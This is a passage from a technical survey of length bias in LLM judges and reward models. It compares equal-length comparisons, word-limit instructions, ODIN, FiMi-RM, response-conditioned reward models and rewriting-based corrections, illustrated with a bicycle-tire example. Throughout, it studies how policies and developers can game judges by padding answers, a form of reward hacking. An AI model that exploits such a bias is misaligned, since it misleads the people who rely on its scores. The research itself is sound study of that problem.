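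AdapAlpaca therefore estimates how well a model uses its words compared with GPT-4 writing at roughly the same length. An answer gets credit for containing more information than the reference, but not for the information that an answer of its length usually contains. This fits poorly with Hu and colleagues' own definition of quality, which includes information mass. They equalize information mass because a model can raise its score simply by writing more.

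Comparing an answer with a reference of similar length can also hide verbosity. In one of their examples, a model uses more than 575 words to answer whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter reference, while human voters preferred the reference. When the reference was nearly as long as the answer, GPT-4 and the voters agreed, but that comparison could not show that both texts were far longer than the question needed.

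The ranges are also wide. The cyclist's three answers all have fewer than 200 words, so AdapAlpaca would compare them with the same reference answer. It would treat the short and complete answers as equally long, and any length bias the judge has would still affect the result.

Writing a new reference answer for each length range also changes the content, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation. At 30 words, the complete answer might become: "Take the wheel off, lever one side of the tire over the rim, remove the old tube and any thorn, fit the new tube, refit the tire and inflate it." This version still mentions the thorn but doesn't explain how to find it or why it matters, which a beginner would need to know. Likewise, a model that writes 60 words instead of 30 may add a useful step or only encouragement. *JudgmentBench* has the same problem, because regenerating legal documents at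 a new length may have changed more than their length.

### Pairs that are already similar in length

Selecting pairs of similar length avoids the need to rewrite answers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used this method to test a new reward model trained to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The new model and an ordinary reward model each selected the best of 64 answers, and an AI judge compared their selections. The researchers also used each model's selections to train a policy. To make sure that longer answers didn't explain the new model's success, they kept only pairs of non-identical answers whose lengths differed by at most 3 tokens.

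The new reward model won 58% and 57% of these comparisons in the two best-of-N tests, and 52% after training. These results are reassuring, but each test started with about 3,000 prompts and ended with only 100 to 250 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is 6 to 10 percentage points, so the 52% could easily be due to chance.

In *RPC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lost fewer questions because they had more answers to choose from. They collected 28 models' answers to 300 questions about research papers. For each question, they picked the three answers closest in length, and people judged each pair for correctness and completeness. They used the votes to check how well AI judges agreed with people. This method works well for testing judges, but it doesn't rank the 28 models under normal conditions, because it rarely selects answers from a model that usually writes much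 more than the others.

Similar-length pairs can also be unusual in other ways. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted the pairs in two benchmarks by relative length and compared a judge called JEV with GPT-6. Only 365 of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench and 169 of 350 from JudgeBench contained answers whose lengths were within 15% of each other.

| Benchmark and pairs | JEV's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
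| RewardBench, similar length | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| RewardBench, wrong answer more than twice as long | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| RewardBench, wrong answer less than half as long | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| JudgeBench, similar length | 75.1% | 94.1% |
| JudgeBench, wrong answer up to twice as long | 86.0% | 90.7% |

On RewardBench, both judges were more accurate on pairs of similar length than on very unequal ones. Length bias can't easily explain this, because accuracy was about as low when the wrong answer was much shorter as when it was much longer. On JudgeBench, the gap between the judges was 19 points for pairs of similar length but only 5 when the wrong answer was longer. A developer who looked only at pairs of similar length would overestimate both judges on RewardBench, and would find JEV unusually weak on JudgeBench. Neither judge showed an overall length preference. When lengths differed on RewardBench,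 for instance, GPT-6 chose the longer answer 49.4% of the time, and the longer answer was right 49.9% of the time.

Selection is a bigger problem when one chatbot usually writes more than the other. Suppose one usually explains how to find the thorn and the other usually doesn't. Their answers will tend to be equally long when the thorough chatbot is unusually brief or the other is unusually wordy. Those pairs are weak evidence of how the two chatbots normally compare.

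*JudgeBench* (2024) reduces this problem by sampling both answers from the same model. Correct and incorrect answers average 562 and 561 tokens, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the longer one. Still, in more than half of the pairs, the two answers differ in length by over 15%. *JudgeSense* (2026) balances its test set so that the longer answer wins exactly half the time. The longer answer had won about 70% of the original human comparisons, and balancing removed 102 items and left 130. As with balanced training data, this requires no assumption about why the longer answers won, but some of the discarded wins may have been deserved.

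Training can also use length matching. In *SERL* (2025), the reward for an answer is the share of comparisons it wins against the policy's other answers to the same question, but only comparisons between answers of similar length count. The winner's length divided by the loser's must be between 1 − α and 1 + α. When the complete answer beats the short one, this ratio is 2, so the win doesn't count for any α below 1. The complete answer can still earn a reward by beating the padded one. This trains the policy to write useful sentences instead of filler, but gives it no direct signal that a longer, more complete answer is better than a short one.

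### When the two controls disagree

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared matching with regression on more recent models. Three AI judges ranked the models on AlpacaEval, and he then adjusted the rankings with each method. For matching, he used only questions on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length in characters. For regression, he used a logistic regression evaluated at zero length difference.

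All three judges originally ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. With length controlled, the order depended on the judge and the method. Two of the judges ranked Claude Opus 4.5 higher on the matched questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above the larger Flash on the matched questions but below it in the regression (85.4% versus 86.3%).

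Neither method is necessarily wrong. The regression uses every question but relies on a formula to predict results at equal length. Matching avoids the formula but may leave each model with a different set of questions. A 25% tolerance also leaves room for extra content, since it allows 60 more words in a 240-word answer, twice as many as the complete answer needs to deal with the thorn.

Other rankings held under both adjustments with all three judges, including one that Ayyagari had not expected. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B. Its answers were longer, but the adjustments would have removed an advantage due only to length.

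### Telling the model how much to write

The models discussed so far were not told that length mattered. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length is often undefined until someone specifies it. A request for information on the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop.

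The researchers, from Meta and New York University, therefore added a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval questions. For each question, the limit was the length of the shortest answer from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that answer also served as the baseline. A model that exceeded the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, an AI judge compared its answer with the baseline without seeing the limit.

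| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate when within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

The last column follows from the other two, since every answer over the limit counts as a loss. Llama 3 70B had the highest overall win rate because it usually kept to the limit. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest win rate among answers within the limit, although it may have kept to the limit mainly on easier questions. The overall score combines the ability to follow a limit with the quality of the answers, so developers should look at both.

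A word limit changes what counts as a good answer. If the cyclist asks for at most 30 words, the complete answer is too long, and a version that compresses the thorn warning into three words is better than one that omits it. The models write their answers for that limit, so nobody has to guess how a judge would have rated them at another length.

However, a limit removes the reward only for length beyond it. If the cyclist allows 60 words, the short and padded answers both qualify, and a judge with a mild length preference will still give the padded one 0.3 points more. Each limit here was the length of the shortest of three answers, which may sometimes have been too short for a complete answer. The benchmark doesn't test requests for a minimum length.

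The researchers used the same idea to make training data. From a pair in which the complete answer was preferred to the short one, they would create two new pairs, each with a word limit. The complete answer still wins under a limit of 70 words, but loses under a limit of 45 because it is too long. Compared with ordinary DPO, DPO with these added pairs reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's violations from 65.8% to 7.1% and raised its win rate under the limits from 4.6% to 13.6%. Length-regularized DPO at its stronger setting left violations at 45%, because it made the model write less in general but didn't teach it to follow the length the user asked for.

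Lamparth and colleagues cited a length-controlled win rate that varied between 23% and 29%. It comes from a smaller model trained in this way. The researchers asked the model for answers of different lengths and scored them on ordinary AlpacaEval. They take the variation as a sign that developers can still game the metric. Some of it may also reflect real differences in quality, since a severe word limit forces an answer to leave things out.

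### When equal length is the right condition

The main objection to equal-length comparison is that some tasks require long answers. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) trained models to give context, distinguish scholarly positions where relevant and avoid oversimplifying. Their answers averaged about 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline. Assessors were more likely to prefer the longer answers, and the paper acknowledges that verbosity may have contributed. But a comparison at 152 words would force the trained models to omit much of what they had learned to include, while one at 340 would require the baseline to write longer answers than it normally does.

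Equal-length comparison is still often useful for answering a narrower question, such as whether a new training method did anything besides make answers longer. If the new model still wins at equal length, as Tülu 2 did after DPO, then extra length alone can't explain its advantage. If the advantage disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the extra words may have been padding or may have made the answers better.

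Comparing answers at equal length is also right when space is limited, as in a voice assistant, a text message or a summary with a word count. Telling the model the limit is then better than adjusting the scores statistically, because the model can select what to leave out. On a public leaderboard, developers have an incentive to pad their models' answers, so an imperfect correction may be better than none, especially if the leaderboard also shows the raw win rate and average length.

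None of this shows which chatbot gives the cyclist more useful instructions when there is no word limit. To find that out, people need to judge the answers at the lengths the chatbots choose and check completeness directly. RPC-Bench does something similar by having AI judges score correctness, completeness and conciseness separately. GPT-5's combined score for correctness and completeness was 68.2%, but multiplying it by the conciseness score lowered it to 37.5%. That is a large penalty for extra words, and other tasks might justify a smaller one, but with separate scores a developer can see the penalty and change it.

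## Corrections that depend on the question

For a question such as "Who invented the pneumatic tire?", extra words add little, so most of a judge's preference for longer answers is bias. For the cyclist's question, most of that preference is credit for a step that the shorter answer leaves out. A correction that removes the same length trend from both will remove too little from the first or too much from the second. Fixed penalties can also overcorrect overall. When Ferrara and colleagues tested length-regularized DPO, it removed 77 to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but the policy ended up slightly favoring the shorter answer when two answers clearly differed in length.

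A reward model can adjust to the question only if it uses the question. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, tested this with reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the answers in each test pair but replaced the question with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated question. Accuracy was 56 to 65%, about the same as with the real questions, and the models picked the same answer in at least 85% of pairs. Scores rose with length in all three conditions, and always picking the longer answer would have matched nearly 60% of the labels. This suggests that the models relied partly on length, though they may also have recognized good writing without needing the question.

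### A weight for each question

The adaptive method of Bu and colleagues, which agreed with annotators more often than balancing or ODIN did, adds a third head to ODIN's two. The new head reads only the question and produces a weight w(x) for the length score:

reward(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length(x, y)

The training data are ordinary preference pairs. The loss keeps the terms that separate ODIN's two heads, and it has two other parts:

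- The total reward has to predict which answer the annotator chose.
- The quality score and the length score each have to predict the choice on their own.

In the cyclist example, ODIN discarded a length score of 1.3 points for each of the two long answers. Keeping that score at different weights produces these totals relative to the short answer:

| Weight on the length score | Complete answer | Padded answer |
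|---|---|---|
| 0 (ODIN) | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.77 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.3 | +0.3 |

The fair weight is 0.77. But with these two heads, the ranking loss is lowest at a weight of 1, where the total reward reproduces the annotators' choices, including their length bias. The other parts of the loss don't involve the weight, so they can't move it toward 0.77. In practice, the parts of the loss trade off against each other, and the method did reduce the correlation between reward and length, from 0.66 to 0.32 on the RM-static dialogues, from 0.36 to 0.20 on Stack, and almost to zero on WebGPT. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the developer weights each part, not on evidence about how much of the preference is bias.

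For the same reason, we can't tell whether the weight reflects what users need or what annotators are biased toward. Annotators may favor long answers to legal questions because the law has many exceptions, or because they can't judge legal advice and take length as a sign of expertise. The weight would be high in both cases. Ferrara and colleagues proved that credit can move between reward and bias without changing any predicted vote, and their theorem applies to each question separately. Letting the weight vary by question therefore adds unknowns without adding information to determine them.

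Bu and colleagues tested the weight w on forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. Across the four topics, the adaptive model's sensitivity to length followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than ODIN's did. So the weight captures differences between kinds of questions. But the human correlation is also a length preference, and matching it doesn't show that the preference is justified. A better test would be to ask people who see only the question how much detail the answer needs, and compare their ratings with w.

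The complete answer and the padded one are equally long, so even a perfect weight adds the same amount to both scores, and any difference between them has to come from the quality head.

### Removing a curve, or removing it within groups

Two other methods also rely on preference labels alone, but change which length trend they remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* treats all questions alike but drops the assumption that reward rises with length in a straight line. Its method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

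1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
2. Train a small network that receives only an answer's length, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
3. Continue training the reward model to predict the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's output. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the fitted curve keeps up with the changing scores.

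A curve can fit a length bias that a straight line misses. Suppose answers of 50, 100 and 150 words score 0, 1 and 0 on average. The correlation between score and length is zero, which satisfies ODIN's constraint, even though the reward model scores 100-word answers higher. The small network can learn this pattern, and the third stage then removes it.

If this works perfectly, the average reward is the same at every length. Huang and colleagues also assume this in their calibration method, but it is wrong whenever longer answers are better on average. Knowing the shape of the curve doesn't solve this problem. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, or in some cases declined slightly. A length bias could produce this shape, but so could a fair judge's scores, since the first few sentences often supply most of what a question requires.

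The results are still encouraging. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 81% to 69% on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, but rose from 48% to 66% where they had chosen the shorter one. With the two groups weighted equally, average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 67.7%, so the method did more than exchange one kind of error for another. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same average rose only from 68.8% to 69.7%. A policy trained with DPO on pairs labeled by the corrected Qwen reward model gave answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 when the labels came from the uncorrected model. Its raw win rate against the starting policy was also higher, at 67.3% compared with 61.7%, which a judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain.

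In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a reward that would stay the same if only an answer's length changed. They can't observe such changes directly, so they enforce one consequence of this property, statistical independence between reward and length. They sort answers into length bins and penalize differences between the bins' reward distributions. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and not just their averages.

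Two versions of the penalty were tested. The unconditional version compares all answers across length bins, while the conditional version does this separately among preferred answers and among rejected answers. Suppose a reward model gives every preferred answer 1 point and every rejected answer 0, and annotators preferred 70% of the long answers but only 30% of the short ones. Long answers then average 0.7 points and short ones 0.3. The conditional penalty is zero, because length makes no difference to the score within either group. The unconditional penalty is positive, and the reward model can reduce it only by narrowing the gap between the two averages.

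The conditional version preserves the part of the length preference that goes with winning. This is right if the long answers won because of their content, but it keeps the annotators' bias if the answers won because of their length. The unconditional version removes that part too, which is a mistake when longer answers are better. Li and colleagues also grouped solutions before removing a length trend from their critic, but a computer had checked which of their solutions were correct. Here the groups depend on the annotators' judgments, which may be biased.

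Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama 3 8B with both versions. These policies did better against the starting policy than those trained using an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. A stronger penalty also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher, which confirms that the penalty affects the length preference but doesn't show how strong the penalty should be.

Their tests on other biases suggest that neither version is reliably better. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. After ordinary training, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The conditional version reduced this to 20%, but the unconditional version reduced it only to 63%. But in a test on film reviews, the conditional version lowered accuracy from about 74% to about 59%,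 while the unconditional version raised it to 88%.

### The same answer with and without a length limit

Cai and colleagues use length instructions to add information that preference labels lack. A computer can check whether an answer meets a word limit, so the resulting labels don't depend on an annotator's taste. When two answers both had suitable content but only one met the stated limit, ordinary reward models picked that one only about half the time.

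The obvious approach is to add limits to existing questions and relabel the two answers accordingly. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the reward models quickly learned to check the limits but became worse at judging content. Their own method, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, compares one answer under two versions of the question:

- The preferred answer should score higher with the original question than with a limit it breaks.
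- The rejected answer should score higher with a limit it meets than with the original question.

For example, the complete answer to the cyclist has 60 words, so it should lose points if the question adds "in at most 40 words". The short answer has 30 words and should gain points from the same limit. With x as the original question, x₁ as the question with the broken limit and x₂ as the question with the limit that is met, the added loss is

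−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w) ) − λ log σ( r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and λ balances the two terms. The content of the answer is the same on both sides of each comparison, so it can't explain the difference. Training also uses the original preference pairs.

Both kinds of comparison are necessary. A model trained on only the first kind can learn that any length limit lowers the score, even one the answer meets, while a model trained on only the second can learn that any limit raises it. In the smallest model, leaving out either kind reduced accuracy on content from 70% to between 56% and 59%.

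That accuracy was measured on a test set that GPT-4o rewrote so that the preferred answer was longer in one version of each pair and shorter in the other. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 54 to 61%, ODIN 56 to 68%, and the response-conditioned models 70 to 73%. As in other rewriting experiments, GPT-4o may have changed more than length.

The method also works with DPO after an adjustment. The term Z(x) in the DPO derivation cancels only when both answers are to the same question, so Cai and colleagues start from a modified objective and use the joint probability of question and answer. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the model before DPO, with average length in parentheses.

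| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.4% (261) | 42.5% (248) |
| Length-regularized DPO | 34.2% (235) | 42.6% (216) |
| Response-conditioned DPO | 44.6% (228) | 64.3% (205) |

The last two rows have similar response lengths but very different win rates, so shorter responses alone don't explain the improvement. But with Qwen, even the best method won fewer than half of its comparisons with the model it started from.

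The method also reduces length bias when the question has no length limit, but the reason is less clear. Suppose a reward model adds b points per word to every answer, whatever the question. Each added comparison has the same answer on both sides, so this bonus cancels and b does not affect the added loss. The original pairs still reward the model for reproducing the annotators' bias. The improvement must therefore come from the way the network generalizes. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning to recognize length explicitly helps the model stop using it implicitly as a sign of quality. That is plausible, but it does not guarantee that the remaining weight on length is correct. They tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

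### Rewritten answers as training pairs

Rewriting answers can supply the comparisons that ordinary data lack. Earlier experiments used rewriting to measure bias, but Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used it to make training data. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and had GPT-4o mini write two kinds of variants. The first kind keeps an answer's content but changes its length to match the other answer in the pair. The second keeps the length but makes the content worse, for example by removing details or adding wrong information in their place.

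Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. The procedure is then:

1. Rewrite A at B's length to get A′, rewrite B at A's length to get B′, and repeat this several times.
2. Score the new pairs, A′ against B and A against B′. If the preference reverses in more than half of them, treat the original preference as length bias.
3. For each such pair, train the reward model on the reversed comparisons, for example B over A′.
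4. Also train it to prefer A to A″, a version of A with the same length and worse content.

By this rule, 47% of the pairs showed length bias, and they produced about 412,000 training comparisons. The correction relies on the extra assumption that a rewrite changes only what GPT-4o mini was asked to change. A classifier checked this but accepted more than 99% of the content-preserving rewrites, so either the rewriting was extremely reliable or the check was lenient.

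If the 30-word rewrite of the cyclist's complete answer drops the thorn, the reward model may reverse its preference because the content is worse, and the procedure will record a justified preference for completeness as length bias. A reversal is also likely when two answers were nearly tied, because almost any edit can change their order. The procedure relabels each reversed pair to prefer the answer the reward model favored at equal length, so the model's other biases, such as a bias toward a cheerful tone, can pass into the new labels.

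The damage is limited because the training pair contains the shortened rewrite rather than the complete answer, so the reward model never directly learns to reject the complete answer. The pairs with worse content even train it to prefer the complete answer to something like the padded one. But nearly all the new comparisons are between answers of similar length, so they provide no direct evidence on whether the complete answer should beat the short one. The model's ranking of those two has to come from the weight it gives to content.

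The reward models trained this way were weak. Their average accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, about what guessing would score. The evidence from trained policies is better. Kim and colleagues' best policy wrote answers about half as long as those from a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model, and its raw win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 33%, compared with 28% for the other policy. An ODIN policy with answers of similar length won only 11% of the time, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

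### Adding back the quality trend

A more direct approach is to measure how quality changes with length and leave that part of the trend in the score. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) did this for uncertainty scores, which estimate how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Many of these scores use the output's token probabilities, so they change with length even when quality doesn't.

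Their method fits one straight line to uncertainty as a function of length and subtracts it. For tasks where quality also depends on length, it fits a second line to measured quality and restores that trend:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − uncertainty trend − quality trend

The second minus sign is there because higher quality should mean lower uncertainty. The quality measurements come from outside the model. For math problems, the measure is whether the final answer is right, and for news summaries, it is an automatic score of how well the summary agrees with the article.

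Whether quality rose or fell with length depended on the task. Longer summaries scored slightly higher, while longer math solutions were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so for that task the researchers subtracted only the uncertainty trend.

The measure of success was how well the corrected scores ranked outputs by quality, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On math problems, the two scores that average over tokens improved by 0.08 and 0.09, while those based on the whole sequence's probability hardly changed. Improvements on summaries were only 0.01 to 0.03. The main results compare the corrected scores with the original ones, so they don't show how much the add-back step contributed beyond subtraction.

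A similar correction could work for reward models, although Vashurin and colleagues tested only uncertainty scores. The formula would be

corrected reward = reward − reward trend + quality trend

For the cyclist's three answers, the reward trend is 1.3 points per 30 words, and 1 of those points is the quality trend. Subtracting the reward trend and adding back the quality trend gives the fair scores. The complete answer gets 2.3 − 1.3 + 1 = 2 points more than the short one, and the padded answer gets 0.3 − 1.3 + 1 = 0 more. In the regression, adding back a·cov(Q, L)/var(L) means the correction removes only b.

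A measured quality trend would also tell developers what fraction of the fitted trend to subtract in Huang and colleagues' calibration.

The quality scores must be on the same scale as the rewards. A checklist might count the thorn step as one item, while the reward model adds 2 points for it. A developer can find the conversion by comparing answers of equal length. The complete answer has one more item than the padded one and scores 2 points higher, so each item is worth 2 points. If the developer used 1 point per item instead, the quality trend would be only 0.5, and the padded answer would end up half a point below the short one.

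The quality scores must also be free of length bias. If the person or model grading the answers gives 0.3 points for every 30 extra words, the measured quality trend is 1.3, and the correction adds back everything it subtracted. A grader whose reference answer omits the thorn makes the opposite error, giving the complete answer no credit for including it. The trend can even change sign between tasks, so a developer would have to fit it separately for different kinds of questions.

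### What each source of information can settle

FiMi-RM and the causal penalties use no information beyond the preference data, so they can't determine how much of a length preference is justified. The other methods draw on four sources of additional information, which can be used to answer different questions.

| Source | What a developer can learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Where annotators favor length most | The pattern includes their bias |
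| Length instructions | Whether an answer fits a stated limit | Most questions have no stated limit |
| Rewritten answers | How much length alone changes the score | The rewrite adds or loses content |
| Reference answers | How quality changes with length | The grading or the reference is itself biased |

Length instructions are the easiest reliable source to produce, because a program can write the limits and count the words. They are enough when users say how long an answer should be, but the cyclist didn't specify a length. In that case, rewritten answers and reference answers are more useful because together they measure both parts of the length trend. Good rewrites estimate the direct effect of length (0.3 points per 30 words), and good reference grading estimates the part due to quality (1 point).

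Either measurement would be enough in principle, since subtracting it from the total of 1.3 gives the other, but having both allows a check. If the rewrites gave a direct effect of 0.8 points and reference grading gave a quality trend of 1 point, the sum would be 1.8, so at least one measurement would be wrong. Shortening the complete answer might have removed the thorn, for example. A sum of 1.3 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the two errors could cancel.

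Grading every answer against a reference would be too expensive, but a developer could grade a sample from each type of question and train a question-based weight like Bu and colleagues' to predict how measured quality changes with length on new questions. As far as the grading is accurate, the weight would reflect what longer answers contribute to each type of question rather than how much annotators liked them.
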